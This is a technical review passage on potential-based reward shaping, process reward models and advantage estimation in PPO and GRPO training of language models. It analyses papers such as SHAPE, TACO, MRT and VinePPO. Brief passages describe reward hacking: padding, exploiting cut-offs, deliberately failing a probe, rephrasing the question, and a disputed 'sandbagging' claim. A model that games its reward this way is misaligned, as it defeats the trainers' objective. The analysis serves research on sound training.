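It would be convenient to take any reward an expert suggests and convert it into a harmless potential. A method called dynamic potential-based advice tried to do this. It learns a second value function, $\Phi$, for the negative of the expert's reward, and uses changes in $\Phi$ as the bonus. Once $\Phi$ has converged, its Bellman equation makes the average bonus equal to the expert's reward:

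$$\mathbb{E}\left[\gamma\Phi(s', a') - \Phi(s, a)\right] = R^{\mathrm{expert}}(s, a).$$

The original proof concluded that shaping preserves the optimal policy if $\Phi$ starts at zero everywhere. Behboudian and colleagues showed that the proof is flawed because the shaped values differ from the true ones by the current potential, $\Phi_t(s, a)$, not the initial one. The current potential depends on the action and is no longer zero.

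They tested this on a two-by-two grid with a reward of 1 at the goal and an expert who rewarded moves away from it. The agent never settled on the shortest route, even with more exploration. Adding the current potential back before each choice restored the optimal policy, consistent with the corrected proof. But when the expert gave good advice, the corrected agent learned more slowly than one with no advice. Good advice made the potential more negative over time, so adding back its latest value discouraged the actions the expert had recommended.

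The failure is expected given the equation above. If the average bonus equals the expert's reward, the agent maximizes the task reward plus the expert's reward, so bad advice can change the best policy. For text, the same conflict arises in the terminal potential.

Behboudian and colleagues' alternative does not change the reward. The agent learns the ordinary values from the task reward, and the advice only biases its choice of action, with a weight that falls to zero over training. With good advice, the agent learned faster on a 20-by-20 grid and in a pole-balancing task. It also found the optimal policy despite bad advice on the small grid, but there the researchers made the weight fall faster for bad advice than for good. A trainer could do this in advance only by knowing how good the advice was.

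### What shaping preserves and what it doesn't promise

Shaping preserves the ranking of all policies if the start state is fixed, the shaping term uses the same discount as the return, and the terminal potential is zero. This is useful for language models because a network with a fixed set of parameters can represent only some policies, and shaping preserves the ranking among those too. When a trainer averages over many prompts, each prompt can have its own potential, since the policy doesn't affect which prompts it gets.

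The result also holds with a KL penalty, where the optimal policy balances expected return against closeness to the reference model. Shaping lowers every policy's expected return by the same constant and leaves the KL term unchanged, so the optimal policy stays the same. Knowing only that shaping preserves the policy with the highest expected return would not be enough to show this. These results concern expected returns, and shaping can still change individual PPO and GRPO updates, which use advantages estimated from a limited number of samples.

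Shaping doesn't necessarily speed up learning. In theory, adding a constant to the potential of every non-final state changes every return by the same amount, so it should not change which policy is best. But Bahrpeyma cites experiments with neural networks in which such a shift changed how well shaping worked.

Potential-based shaping also doesn't solve exploration. If a model never samples a correct answer to a problem, its outcome rewards are all 0. With a terminal potential of zero, the shaped totals are all equal too, so the expected gradient is zero with or without shaping. In this situation, step scores can push the model towards better attempts on average only if they change the objective. Bahrpeyma describes a similar result on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game where an agent must explore for a long time to find rewards. Exploration bonuses corrected to preserve the optimal policy,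 using methods modelled on potential-based shaping, did no better there than exploration without a bonus.

Potential-based shaping preserves whatever the outcome reward favours, including responses it rewards by mistake. In PURE, the answer checker accepted some repetitive responses. With a shaping bonus whose terminal potential is zero, those responses would still have tied with genuine solutions for the highest return.

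## What shaping does to PPO and group-relative updates

What potential-based shaping does to a PPO or GRPO update depends on how the code turns rewards into advantages.

### Shaping as a baseline

Set $\gamma = 1$ and the terminal potential to zero. The shaped return-to-go at step $k$ is

$$G'_k = \sum_{j=k}^{K}\left(r_j + \Phi(s_j) - \Phi(s_{j-1})\right) = G_k - \Phi(s_{k-1}).$$

The prefix $s_{k-1}$ is fixed before the model writes step $k$, so its potential acts as a baseline. If the code uses full returns, a correctly shaped reward therefore gives the same expected gradient as the outcome reward alone at every policy during training, and changes only the noise in the gradient estimate.

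In the running example, the potential is the latest step score, or 0.5 for the prompt, and the outcome rewards are 1 for response A and 0 for response B. The shaped returns-to-go are then 0.5, 0.1 and 0.2 for A's steps, and −0.5, −0.9, −0.9, −0.9 and −0.2 for B's.

The faulty fourth step gets −0.9, the same as the two good steps before it. The PRM gave the faulty step a low score, but a step's credit is the outcome minus the previous step's score, so its own score isn't used. The credit is right only when averaged over many samples. Suppose the scores are true chances of success. From a prefix scored 0.9, nine attempts in ten succeed and get +0.1, and one fails and gets −0.9, so the average is zero. After the faulty step, only two attempts in ten succeed, so that step's average credit is 0.2 − 0.9 = −0.7. The outcome reward alone gives averages of 0.9 and 0.2, which also differ by 0.7.

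What the PRM can offer here is less noise. If the chance of success from a prefix is $p$ and the code subtracts $b$ from the outcome, the mean squared weight is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(R - b)^2\right] = p(1-p) + (p-b)^2.$$

This is only a rough measure of noise because it ignores differences in the size of the log-probability gradients. For $p = 0.9$, an accurate potential cuts the measure from 0.9 to 0.09. But if the PRM gives 0.9 to a prefix from which the model succeeds one time in ten, the measure rises from 0.1 to 0.73. By this measure, a potential reduces noise only if it lies between zero and twice the true chance of success, so the main risk is overrating a prefix that is unlikely to succeed.

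### A critic that has learned the potential

PPO also subtracts a critic's prediction. A critic trained on shaped rewards learns to predict shaped returns, so its target is the ordinary value minus the potential. Write $V$ for an ordinary critic and suppose the shaped critic has become $V' = V - \Phi$. Its one-step error is

$$\delta'_t = r_t + \gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t) + \gamma V'(s_{t+1}) - V'(s_t) = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t) = \delta_t.$$

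Each one-step error is the same with or without shaping. GAE is a weighted sum of these errors, so shaping leaves the advantages unchanged for any $\lambda$, and it therefore has no effect, not even on the noise.

Shaping can therefore matter only while the critic hasn't learned to account for the potential. With shaping, a critic that initially predicts zero everywhere gives the same advantages as a critic that initially predicts $\Phi$ without shaping. This is the PPO counterpart of Wiewiora's result about initial values, although the two critics' advantages can differ later in training because the critics are neural networks with different targets.

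The table gives the advantages for such an untrained critic, treating each step as one action.

| | $\lambda = 0$ | $\lambda = 0.5$ | $\lambda = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response A, outcome only | 0, 0, 1 | 0.25, 0.5, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Response A, shaped | 0.4, −0.1, 0.2 | 0.4, 0, 0.2 | 0.5, 0.1, 0.2 |
| Response B, outcome only | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Response B, shaped | 0.4, 0, 0, −0.7, −0.2 | 0.3, −0.2, −0.4, −0.8, −0.2 | −0.5, −0.9, −0.9, −0.9, −0.2 |

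Lowering $\lambda$ helps the update single out the faulty step within a response, which is what people usually want from a PRM. However, it also lets PRM errors bias the update. A wrong score adds noise but no bias at $\lambda = 1$, while at $\lambda = 0$ it changes the expected gradient until the critic learns to correct for it.

### GAE as shaping by the critic

"High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation" (2015), which introduced GAE, describes the method as a form of reward shaping. If the critic $V$ serves as the potential, the shaped reward at each token is $r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$, which is the one-step error $\delta_t$. GAE sums these shaped rewards with a discount of $\gamma\lambda$ instead of $\gamma$.

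At $\lambda = 1$, the two discounts match and the critic's intermediate predictions cancel. Below 1 they don't match, and some of each prediction survives. With $\gamma = 1$,

$$A_t^{\mathrm{GAE}} = \sum_{l \ge 0}\lambda^l r_{t+l} - V(s_t) + (1-\lambda)\sum_{l \ge 0}\lambda^l V(s_{t+l+1}).$$

The term $V(s_t)$ is a baseline that doesn't bias the policy gradient. The last sum can bias it because it contains predictions for states that the chosen token led to. PPO with $\lambda$ below 1 therefore breaks the conditions of the shaping theorem by design.

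With an exact critic, all later shaped rewards average zero given the action, so discounting them reduces noise without adding bias. With an approximate critic, discounting does add bias, but the reduction in noise is often worth it. By the same reasoning, if a PRM's scores estimated the current policy's chance of success, a trainer could use the PRM directly as the critic, with no shaping term.

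### Cancellation within a GRPO group

Outcome-based GRPO gives each response one reward. Correct shaping lowers that reward by $\Phi(s_0)$ for every response to the same prompt. This shift does not change the standard deviation, and subtracting the group mean removes it, so Responses A and B still get advantages of +1 and −1.

The PRM's step scores don't affect this update, so scoring the steps wastes compute. Shaping can change a GRPO update only if the code keeps a separate return for each step or violates one of the theorem's conditions.

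### What changes the direction of the update

The baseline argument holds only if each action's weight shifts by an amount fixed before the action. Ordinary training code violates this condition in several ways, most of which can change the average direction of the update.

**A nonzero terminal potential.** The return-to-go becomes $G_k + \Phi(s_K) - \Phi(s_{k-1})$. The score of the finished response is now part of the objective.

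**Cut-off responses.** Suppose Response B hits the token limit after its third step and the code keeps the last potential. Its total reward is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, compared with −0.5 for finishing with a wrong answer, so training favors running out of tokens when the answer is likely to be wrong. Setting the potential to zero at the cut-off fixes this. Some PPO code adds the critic's prediction at the cut-off, as if the response continued. That code should keep the potential, because the shaped critic predicts the value minus the potential, and the two potential terms cancel.

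**The one-step difference as the whole advantage.** Some methods weight step $k$ by $\Phi(s_k) - \Phi(s_{k-1})$ and ignore everything after it. This is the $\lambda = 0$ case with the PRM as critic. The expected update has the right direction if $\Phi$ is the policy's true value function, but in general this method rewards any step that raises the score. If a restatement after Response B's mistake scores 0.9, its weight is +0.7, and the later failure does not reduce that weight.

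**Division by response length.** GRPO averages over the tokens of each response, so it divides a potential $\Phi(s)$ by the response length $|y|$, which depends on tokens the model hasn't yet written. Take a prefix with a potential of 0.9 and two equally likely continuations, both wrong, which end at 100 and 200 tokens. Their tokens get weights of −0.009 and −0.0045, so the update favours the longer failure. Without shaping, both weights would be zero before any baseline is subtracted. Dividing every response by the same constant avoids this.

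Clipping has no effect in the first update on a batch. Gao and colleagues split each batch into four minibatches, as is common, so the model has already changed by the last three updates. Without clipping, the ratios would still make a baseline cancel in those updates.

With clipping, the shaping terms don't cancel in expectation. Suppose two tokens were equally likely at sampling and both lead to failure, from a prefix with a potential of 0.9. Both get a weight of −0.9. Updates since sampling have moved their probability ratios to 1.3 and 0.7. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, clipping removes the gradient for the token at 0.7, but the token at 1.3 keeps its full gradient, which lowers its probability. Shaping therefore moves probability from the token at 1.3 to the token at 0.7, although both fail equally often and the outcome reward alone would leave their probabilities unchanged.

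### What changes its scale

Multiplying all rewards by the same positive number only changes the effective learning rate. Dividing by a standard deviation can scale rewards differently from prompt to prompt, because the code computes it separately for each one.

If the code normalizes response totals, a correct shaping term doesn't change the standard deviation. If it pools the returns-to-go of all steps, the potentials affect the standard deviation. For Responses A and B together, the standard deviation of the eight step returns is 0.48 with the outcome reward alone and 0.52 with shaping, which makes that prompt's weights about 7% smaller. The relative weights within the prompt don't change. But a prompt whose PRM scores vary widely gets a different scaling factor from one whose scores are steady, so shaping changes how much each prompt contributes to the batch gradient, and therefore the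 gradient's direction. The standard deviation also depends on the sampled responses, so it isn't strictly constant even for one prompt.

Shaping can also affect updates through the optimizer. Gao and colleagues used Adam, which divides each parameter's update by a running estimate of its gradient's size. A good potential reduces gradient noise and so makes that estimate smaller, which can produce larger steps even where the expected gradient is unchanged.

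### The Delta mechanism

Gao and colleagues' Delta remedy looks like potential-based shaping because it replaces each step score with a difference between neighbours. The difference runs the other way, though. It is the current score minus the next one:

$$r_k = \begin{cases} u_k - u_{k+1} & \text{if } k < K-1, \\ u_{K-1} & \text{if } k = K-1, \\ 0 & \text{if } k = K. \end{cases}$$

They drop the last step's score because the success reward already covers that step. When the step rewards are summed from step $k$ onward, every later score cancels and only $u_k$ remains. The return-to-go is therefore $\alpha u_k + R$ for every step before the last and $R$ for the last, where $\alpha$ is the weight on step scores and $R$ is the success reward.

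| Credit before the outcome reward | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|
| Potential-based shaping | −0.5, −0.9, −0.8 | −0.5, −0.9, −0.9, −0.9, −0.2 |
| Delta | 0.9, 0.8, 0 | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.2, 0 |
| Clip with $\eta = 0.8$, then Delta | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, −0.6, 0 |

Shaping subtracts the score of the previous prefix, which the model can no longer affect, whereas Delta adds the score of the step the model is choosing. Delta's added reward therefore depends on the action, and it changes the objective.

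Gao and colleagues emphasize that the total return is bounded, because it equals $\alpha u_1 + R$. If the updates followed the gradient of that total, the PRM would influence only the first step. It influences later steps too because step $k$'s reward contains $u_{k+1}$, which isn't fixed until the model has written step $k+1$, but the update for step $k+1$ treats that reward as past and drops it. Delta therefore doesn't follow the gradient of its total return. It trains each step to raise its own score and the chance of success, without accounting for later steps' scores.

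Because of this, a step gains nothing from how many well-scored steps follow it, so Delta resists the runaway padding caused by summed scores. A smaller incentive to pad remains, since ending the response earns no step score, while writing one more step earns up to $\alpha$. With Gao and colleagues' weights of 1 for step scores and 5 for success, a restatement scored 0.9 earns more on average than finishing immediately unless it lowers the chance of success by more than 18 percentage points. Their Delta run kept its accuracy over five epochs, so this incentive did no visible damage there.

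Applying Clip first removes it. No step can then score above zero, and in Response B only the faulty step receives nonzero credit. The combination is a sensible local penalty for bad steps, but the shaping theorem does not explain why it works.

### An invariance proof with a terminal score

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning*, claim policy invariance for a reward that scores the whole reasoning trace. They trained a "thinking reward model" on 103,000 pairs of traces, all with correct answers, in which a language model had judged one trace to be better organized and more efficient than the other. During GRPO training, they combine its score $q$, squeezed into the range from 0 to 1, with the verified outcome $R$:

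$$r = R\,(1 - \alpha + \alpha q), \qquad \alpha = 0.2.$$

A wrong answer gets 0, and a correct one gets between 0.8 and 1. According to their theorem, this preserves the set of optimal policies. In the proof, the potential of a prefix is its thinking score if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise. The potential differences add up to the score of the finished response, multiplied by a power of the discount.

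The terminal potential isn't zero and differs between responses, but the proof repeats the Bellman argument, which requires it to be zero. The potential also depends on whether the final answer is correct, which the prefix alone doesn't determine.

The claim fails when, for example, a prompt has two correct responses with thinking scores of 0.9 and 0.5. Under the outcome reward, always writing either one is optimal. Under the combined reward they earn 0.98 and 0.90, so only the first is optimal. A policy free to choose any response will still choose a correct one if there is one. But when policies are imperfect, the combined reward can favor the less accurate one. A policy that is right 60% of the time with a thinking score of 0.3 earns 0.516, while one that is right 55% of the time with a score of 0.9 earns 0.539.

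Zhang and colleagues want to distinguish between correct traces that receive the same outcome reward, which conflicts with the theorem. If their bonus met the conditions for invariance, it would be the same for every response in a group, and GRPO would subtract it away. Instead, a group of two correct responses with rewards of 0.98 and 0.90 gets advantages of +1 and −1, because dividing by the standard deviation magnifies the small gap.

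The results suggest that the changed objective is useful. On three models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, adding the thinking reward raised average accuracy on both science and mathematics benchmarks by 2.0 to 3.9 points over the outcome reward alone. These gains support using the thinking reward, but they can't be evidence that it left the objective unchanged.

### TACO's difference between two probes

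*TACO* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) states its guarantee more carefully. It trains an agent that answers questions about images and can write code to crop or enlarge part of the picture. To value a tool call, it makes the agent answer once just before the call and again after seeing the result and reasoning about it. A checker scores each answer +1 if correct, −1 if wrong and 0 if missing. The call's value is the second score minus the first.

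The paper treats the checker's score as a potential and invokes the shaping theorem, which requires the terminal potential to be zero. It calls this "a soundness argument rather than an end-to-end invariance guarantee" because GRPO normalizes the differences across a group and the probe only approximates a state's value. The paper does not claim that the method reduces variance, and notes that taking a difference can increase it.

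A more basic obstacle is that the code never subtracts the second probe's score, which is in effect a terminal potential because the probe comes when the model has finished reasoning. If the code did subtract it, the tool call's value would disappear from the total. The code also subtracts the first probe's score without having added it when the model reached that probe.

The missing term matters for the reasoning before the call. For example, two responses might both end with the correct answer. In the first, the model already had the right answer before using the tool, so the call's value is 0. In the second, the tool corrected a wrong answer, so the value is 2. In a group of two, their advantages are −1 and +1. Feng and colleagues apply this advantage to the whole response when the value isn't negative, so the update discourages the reasoning in the first response, which solved the problem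 without help. This advantage has a weight of only 0.15, against 1 for the final answer, which limits the effect.

Rewarding the difference between the two probe scores does prevent another exploit. If the reward is their sum, the model can gain by writing its answer early, where both probes will copy it. Writing a correct answer early raises both scores equally, so the difference stays at zero. In one comparison, average accuracy on five benchmarks was 67.5% with the sum and 72.0% with the difference. The model could still raise the difference by getting the first probe wrong on purpose.

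The 7-billion-parameter agent averaged 68.1% across twelve benchmarks, against 63.7% for the best other agent tested that works on images through code. These agents differ in training data as well as rewards, so the comparison of sum and difference is better evidence about the credit rule.

### SHAPE's length-dependent discount

Ai, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *SHAPE*, change the objective deliberately. They divide a response into segments at points where the model is uncertain about the next token. At each boundary they make the model answer immediately, several times, within about 16 tokens. The fraction of correct answers is the potential. For segment $k$, which leads from $s_{k-1}$ to $s_k$, the advantage is

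$$A_k = R + \alpha\left(\gamma_k\,\Phi(s_k) - \Phi(s_{k-1})\right), \qquad \alpha = 0.3.$$

The discount $\gamma_k$ falls from 1 towards 0.9 as the segment gets longer. Tokens where the model was uncertain then receive more of the advantage.

The method has two of the departures described above. It uses a one-step difference as part of the advantage, and its discount doesn't match the undiscounted outcome. The one-step difference would be fairly harmless if $\Phi$ were the policy's true value function and $\gamma_k$ were 1, because the expected update would then be $1 + \alpha$ times the ordinary one. But the forced answers measure the model's chance of answering correctly now, which may be far below its chance of succeeding if it continues. A necessary early step can leave this potential at zero.

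The mismatched discount penalizes length, and the penalty grows with the potential. At a discount of 0.95, a segment that makes no progress has a shaping term of −0.045 if the potential is 0.9, but only −0.005 if it is 0.1. The penalty for long segments that add nothing is therefore largest when the model could already answer. Ai and colleagues acknowledge that this "theoretically alters the original policy" and argue that the original objective should have accounted for token use.

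Instead of invariance, they prove that if $\alpha$ is below 0.5, the segment advantages of a correct response always sum to more than those of a wrong one. The sum is at least $1 - \alpha$ for a correct response and at most $\alpha$ for a wrong one. The update never uses this sum, because each segment gets its own advantage. The result rules out a short wrong answer outscoring a long correct one, but it doesn't establish which policy training will reach.

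They also work out how low the discount can go before it penalizes progress. With eight forced answers per boundary, the hardest case is a rise from 7/8 to 1, which requires a discount above 0.875. Setting the minimum discount to 0.7 shortened responses by about a quarter compared with their standard setting, but accuracy collapsed. A minimum of 0.8 also violates the condition, and they report no collapse there, so their claim that the collapse at 0.7 was mathematically inevitable is too strong.

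Their comparison includes Meta Reinforcement Fine-Tuning (MRT), an earlier method that uses the same kind of potential. As they describe it, its advantage is

$$A_k^{\mathrm{MRT}} = R + \alpha\left(R - \Phi(s_{k-1})\right) = (1+\alpha)R - \alpha\,\Phi(s_{k-1}).$$

The bonus equals the shaped return-to-go from the start of this section, so in expectation MRT is outcome-only training with a larger learning rate and a baseline. The table gives average accuracy and response length over five mathematics benchmarks.

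| Starting model | GRPO | MRT | SHAPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 52.1%, 6,111 tokens | 51.9%, 4,632 tokens | 54.7%, 4,165 tokens |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview | 55.6%, 5,416 tokens | 57.1%, 4,238 tokens | 59.4%, 3,765 tokens |
| Qwen3-4B | 74.4%, 9,650 tokens | 74.2%, 8,295 tokens | 77.5%, 7,404 tokens |

SHAPE is 2.6 to 3.8 points more accurate than GRPO and uses 23% to 32% fewer tokens. MRT's accuracy is almost the same as GRPO's on two of the three models, as one would expect if its shaping acts as a baseline. MRT's shorter responses are harder to explain this way. Less gradient noise could bring training to a different point after the same number of updates, or clipping and normalization could have changed the direction of the updates.

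Ai and colleagues claim that MRT rewards "sandbagging", in which the model enters a bad state on purpose to earn a larger bonus for recovering. They observed that late in MRT training, the share of segments that lowered the potential became erratic and sometimes jumped. The formula gives no such incentive on average. The recovery does get a larger weight, but the step into the bad state gets a lower expected return, and subtracting the potential afterwards can't make up for that. The jumps could come from noise or from the departures listed earlier.

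SHAPE's ablations don't show how much of its gain comes from the potential and how much from the length penalty. A fixed discount of 0.9, which penalizes short and long segments at the same rate, increased token use by 13% on the 2024 AIME problems and by 22% on the 2025 set. That supports making the discount depend on length. The ablations don't include a discount of 1, which would remove the length penalty but keep the step-level differences.

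## Step scores that measure progress

*Rewarding Progress* scores a step by its progress, the change in a separate prover policy's chance of reaching the correct answer. Write $V^\mu(s)$ for that chance when the prover $\mu$ continues from prefix $s$. The progress of step $k$ is

$$A^\mu_k = V^\mu(s_k) - V^\mu(s_{k-1}).$$

Adding a step to a prefix gives exactly one new prefix, so $V^\mu(s_k)$ is also the prover's Q-value for that step, and progress is the prover's advantage. During training, each step gets the weight

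$$Q^\pi(s_{k-1}, z_k) + \alpha A^\mu_k,$$

where $Q^\pi$ is the chance of success after the step for the policy in training, and $\alpha$ sets the prover's influence. The outcome $R$ of the sampled response can stand in for $Q^\pi$, which makes the credit $R + \alpha A^\mu_k$.

### Summed progress and one-step progress

Suppose a trainer instead gives the progress values to ordinary reinforcement learning code as step rewards. A finished response leaves nothing for the prover to complete, so $V^\mu(s_K) = R$ for every prover, and the return-to-go is

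$$\sum_{j=k}^{K} A^\mu_j = V^\mu(s_K) - V^\mu(s_{k-1}) = R - V^\mu(s_{k-1}).$$

With the outcome reward included, step $k$ gets

$$R + \alpha\left(R - V^\mu(s_{k-1})\right) = (1+\alpha)R - \alpha V^\mu(s_{k-1}).$$

This has the same form as MRT's advantage, so the last term is again a baseline. The expected update is the outcome-only update multiplied by $1+\alpha$, whichever prover the trainer picks.

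*Rewarding Progress* avoids this cancellation by defining its objective over prefixes from the previous version of the policy and holding those prefixes fixed when computing the gradient. Each step is therefore credited with its own progress and not with that of later steps.

The table compares the two uses at $\alpha = 1$. Response A's prover chances are 0.5 at the prompt, 0.9 and 0.8 after the next two steps, and 1 at the end because its answer is right. Response C has the same first two steps but reaches a wrong answer, so its chances are 0.5, 0.9, 0.8 and 0. Response D starts badly and also reaches a wrong answer, so its chances are 0.5, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.

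| | Progress | Credit with summed progress | Credit with one-step progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response A (correct) | +0.4, −0.1, +0.2 | 1.5, 1.1, 1.2 | 1.4, 0.9, 1.2 |
| Response C (wrong) | +0.4, −0.1, −0.8 | −0.5, −0.9, −0.8 | 0.4, −0.1, −0.8 |
| Response D (wrong) | −0.2, 0, −0.3 | −0.5, −0.3, −0.3 | −0.2, 0, −0.3 |

Suppose the policy is too weak to solve this problem, so all its attempts look like C or D. With summed progress, both opening steps get −0.5, so the update favors neither. With one-step progress, C's opening gets +0.4 and D's gets −0.2, so the policy learns to open the way C does, even though none of its attempts with that opening reached a correct answer. Correct potential-based shaping can't help in this way.

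The prover helps by changing what the update favours, but it may favour methods that don't suit the policy. Suppose the policy succeeds 60% of the time with an elementary method and 20% with a sophisticated one, while the prover succeeds 50% and 95% of the time, respectively. At $\alpha = 1$, the sophisticated method gets 0.05 more credit, although the policy is three times as likely to succeed with the elementary one.

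The prover's advantage is its Q-value minus a baseline, $V^\mu(s_{k-1})$. Which one the trainer uses hardly matters for one-step credit, but it matters a great deal when the code sums the values over a response. *Rewarding Progress* reports that reinforcement learning with Q-values from strong provers produced policies that only rephrased the question. A strong prover can succeed from any rephrasing, so each one has a Q-value close to 1, and a sum would reward writing more of them.

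The distinction also matters in search, which compares steps that start from different prefixes. In one illustration, ranking steps by chance of success keeps a step that lowered its prefix's chance by 0.05 and discards one that raised its prefix's chance by 0.20, because the harmful step started from a prefix with a higher chance.

### Why summed advantages are safe and summed Q-values are not

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove the general version of the cancellation. If a policy $\pi$ collects the advantages of any policy $\mu$ as rewards, its expected total is

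$$J_{A^\mu}(\pi) = J(\pi) - J(\mu).$$

The subtracted term doesn't depend on $\pi$, so the policy that is best under these rewards is also best at the original task. This holds even when the environment responds at random, as a search engine or another tool might.

Q-values have no such guarantee, which Jia and colleagues show with a two-step problem. The first step goes to state b or state c and earns no reward. At b, the better action earns 1 and the worse one earns 0. At c, the better action earns 2/3 and the worse one earns 1/2. The policy $\mu$ goes to b first and would take the worse action in either state, so its Q-value is 0 for going to b and 1/2 for going to c.

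| Route | Actual return | Sum of Q-values | Sum of advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| b, better action | 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| b, worse action | 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 |
| c, better action | 2/3 | 1/2 + 2/3 = 7/6 | 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3 |
| c, worse action | 1/2 | 1/2 + 1/2 = 1 | 1/2 + 0 = 1/2 |

Summing Q-values favours c, so the policy earns a third less than the best possible return. This happens because the Q-value of the first step already includes what $\mu$ would go on to earn, and the sum then adds what the policy earns. Padding isn't the cause, since every route has two steps.

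The same example shows that the theorem doesn't cover one-step credit. At the first choice, the advantage is 0 for b and 1/2 for c, so a policy that chooses only by each step's own advantage also picks c. Adding the policy's own Q-value helps if $\alpha$ is small. If the policy already takes the better second action, its Q-values are 1 for b and 2/3 for c, so the combined credit favours b when $\alpha$ is below 2/3 and c when it is above. The theory's guarantee therefore applies to the version of progress in which the prover has no effect on the expected direction, but not to the version that *Rewarding Progress* recommends.

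Jia and colleagues also show that if the advantage model has root-mean-square error $\varepsilon$, a policy that is optimal under the learned rewards falls short of the true optimum by at most $2H\sqrt{C}\,\varepsilon$. Here $H$ is the number of steps, and $C$ is the largest factor by which any policy could visit a state and action more often than the training data does. For text, where the state is the whole prefix, $C$ can grow exponentially with length, so the bound guarantees little for a PRM that the policy is free to exploit.

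### Choosing the prover

Using the policy itself as the prover only rescales the expected update, since $Q^\pi + \alpha A^\pi$ has the same expected gradient as $(1+\alpha)Q^\pi$. A very weak prover fails from almost every prefix, so its advantages are close to zero. A very strong prover succeeds from almost every prefix, so its advantages are also close to zero until the response commits to a wrong answer. In a failed response, the prover's advantages must add up to $-V^\mu(s_0)$, which is nearly −1 for a strong prover. Almost all of that total falls on the step that makes the failure irreversible, which may be the last one.

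*Rewarding Progress* formalizes the trade-off for an idealized policy that stores a separate probability for every action in every state. The guaranteed improvement from an update grows with the variance of the prover's advantages across the steps the policy might take, and shrinks when the prover and the policy rank those steps in opposite ways. The result doesn't require a strong prover, so one that is weaker than the policy can still improve it.

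One way to build a suitable prover is to sample $K$ completions from the policy and keep a correct one if there is any. From a prefix where the policy succeeds with probability $p$, this best-of-$K$ prover succeeds with probability $1-(1-p)^K$. With $K = 4$, if two possible steps leave the policy with success probabilities of 0.05 and 0.10, the prover's are 0.19 and 0.34, so the gap is about three times as wide. If the policy's probabilities are 0.7 and 0.8, the prover's are 0.992 and 0.998, and the gap shrinks from 0.1 to about 0.006. A best-of-$K$ prover therefore widens the differences between steps on hard problems and narrows them on easy ones. Because its success probability rises whenever $p$ does, an exact best-of-$K$ prover built from the current policy always ranks steps in the same order as the policy's own success probabilities.

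A small experiment tested the effect of prover strength without errors from a learned model. The policy had to write ten tokens that contained a hidden five-token sequence, and it earned a reward only for the complete sequence. The prover was a simple program that could be adjusted to write the next correct token more or less often, and more than 100 sampled continuations gave near-exact values. With a prover of medium strength, the policy reached 100% accuracy in 350 iterations. *Rewarding Progress* reports a tenfold gain in sample efficiency over the outcome reward. The policy began at a strength of about 5 on the prover's scale, and only provers with strengths between 8 and 15 helped.

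### Results on mathematics

For real problems, *Rewarding Progress* trains a model called a process advantage verifier to predict the prover's advantages. The prover generates the training data by producing solutions, then producing new completions from their intermediate steps. The policies were Gemma models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, fine-tuned first on MATH and then on their own correct solutions.

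Adding progress to the outcome reward raised accuracy by 11% for the smaller model and 15% for the larger one. Both gains were more than 7% above those from the outcome reward alone, and the smaller model reached the outcome-only run's accuracy with about a sixth of the training. The trained 2-billion-parameter model also had a higher chance of producing at least one correct answer in $N$ attempts, for every $N$ up to 128. At 64 attempts or more, the outcome-only model did worse on this measure than the fine-tuned model before reinforcement learning. This fits the claim that progress rewards preserve useful opening steps from failed responses.

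These are large gains, but the comparison doesn't show how much they depend on having a separate prover. The best prover for both policies was the fine-tuned 2-billion-parameter model. For the smaller policy, this prover was an earlier version of itself, so the prover's advantages should have been close to the policy's own at the start of training. By the argument above, most of the early benefit would have to come from less noise or from errors in the learned verifier. The prover became weaker than the policy within a few updates, and its influence on the direction of training could have grown after that.

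### VinePPO

If the prover is the current policy, sampling can replace the learned verifier. In *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024), the policy writes $K$ fresh continuations from each step of a training response. The share that succeed, $\hat V(s_k)$, is the same kind of estimate as *Math-Shepherd*'s soft labels, but it comes from the current policy. Every token in a step gets the step's advantage, $\hat V(s_k) - \hat V(s_{k-1})$. At the last step, the actual outcome replaces $\hat V(s_k)$. The policy doesn't train on the extra continuations, and the rest of the algorithm is PPO.

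In expectation, this gives the outcome-only gradient for any $K$, so VinePPO can't steer the policy towards steps that raise a prover's chance of success. But it can reduce noise. If a step leaves the policy's chance of success unchanged at $p$, its true advantage is zero. PPO with $\lambda = 1$ and a perfect critic estimates that advantage as $R - p$, which has variance $p(1-p)$. VinePPO's estimate has variance $2p(1-p)/K$. At $p = 0.5$, the standard deviation is 0.5 for PPO and 0.24 for VinePPO with its default of nine continuations. VinePPO needs at least three continuations to be less noisy than PPO with a perfect critic; with only one, its standard deviation is 0.71.

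Trained critics can be inaccurate. Kazemnejad and colleagues measured the true chance of success at each step with 256 continuations and compared it with the critic's prediction for DeepSeekMath 7B on MATH. The share of predictions within 0.05 of the truth started low and rose to 65% during training, compared with 70–90% for VinePPO. When they sampled five possible next steps from the same prefix, the critic identified the best one only slightly more often than chance for most of training. Yet the critics did well on a standard diagnostic, explaining 70–90% of the variance in values across the tasks. A critic can do that by telling easy problems from hard ones, which doesn't help it judge the steps within a solution.

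Kazemnejad and colleagues ran both methods with the same settings, which they had tuned for PPO, so the comparison isolates the value estimates. VinePPO had higher test accuracy than PPO and GRPO on both MATH and GSM8K, with models of 1.1 and 7 billion parameters. On MATH, it matched PPO's best accuracy in a ninth of the updates with the smaller model and about a third with the larger one. It also took less total time, even though each update took longer. Accuracy improved as they raised $K$ from 1 to 3 to 9, as the noise explanation predicts.

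The step values are often sensible. One problem defined $f(x) = 2x - 3$ and $g(f(x)) = 5 - 4x$ and asked for $g(4)$. The model set out to calculate $f(4)$ instead of finding the $x$ for which $f(x) = 4$, and that step got −0.6. In another solution, though, two routine lines of fraction arithmetic got −0.3 and +0.4, although neither contained a mistake or an insight. Sampling noise may explain part of these scores, and how a line is written can also change how well the model continues from it.

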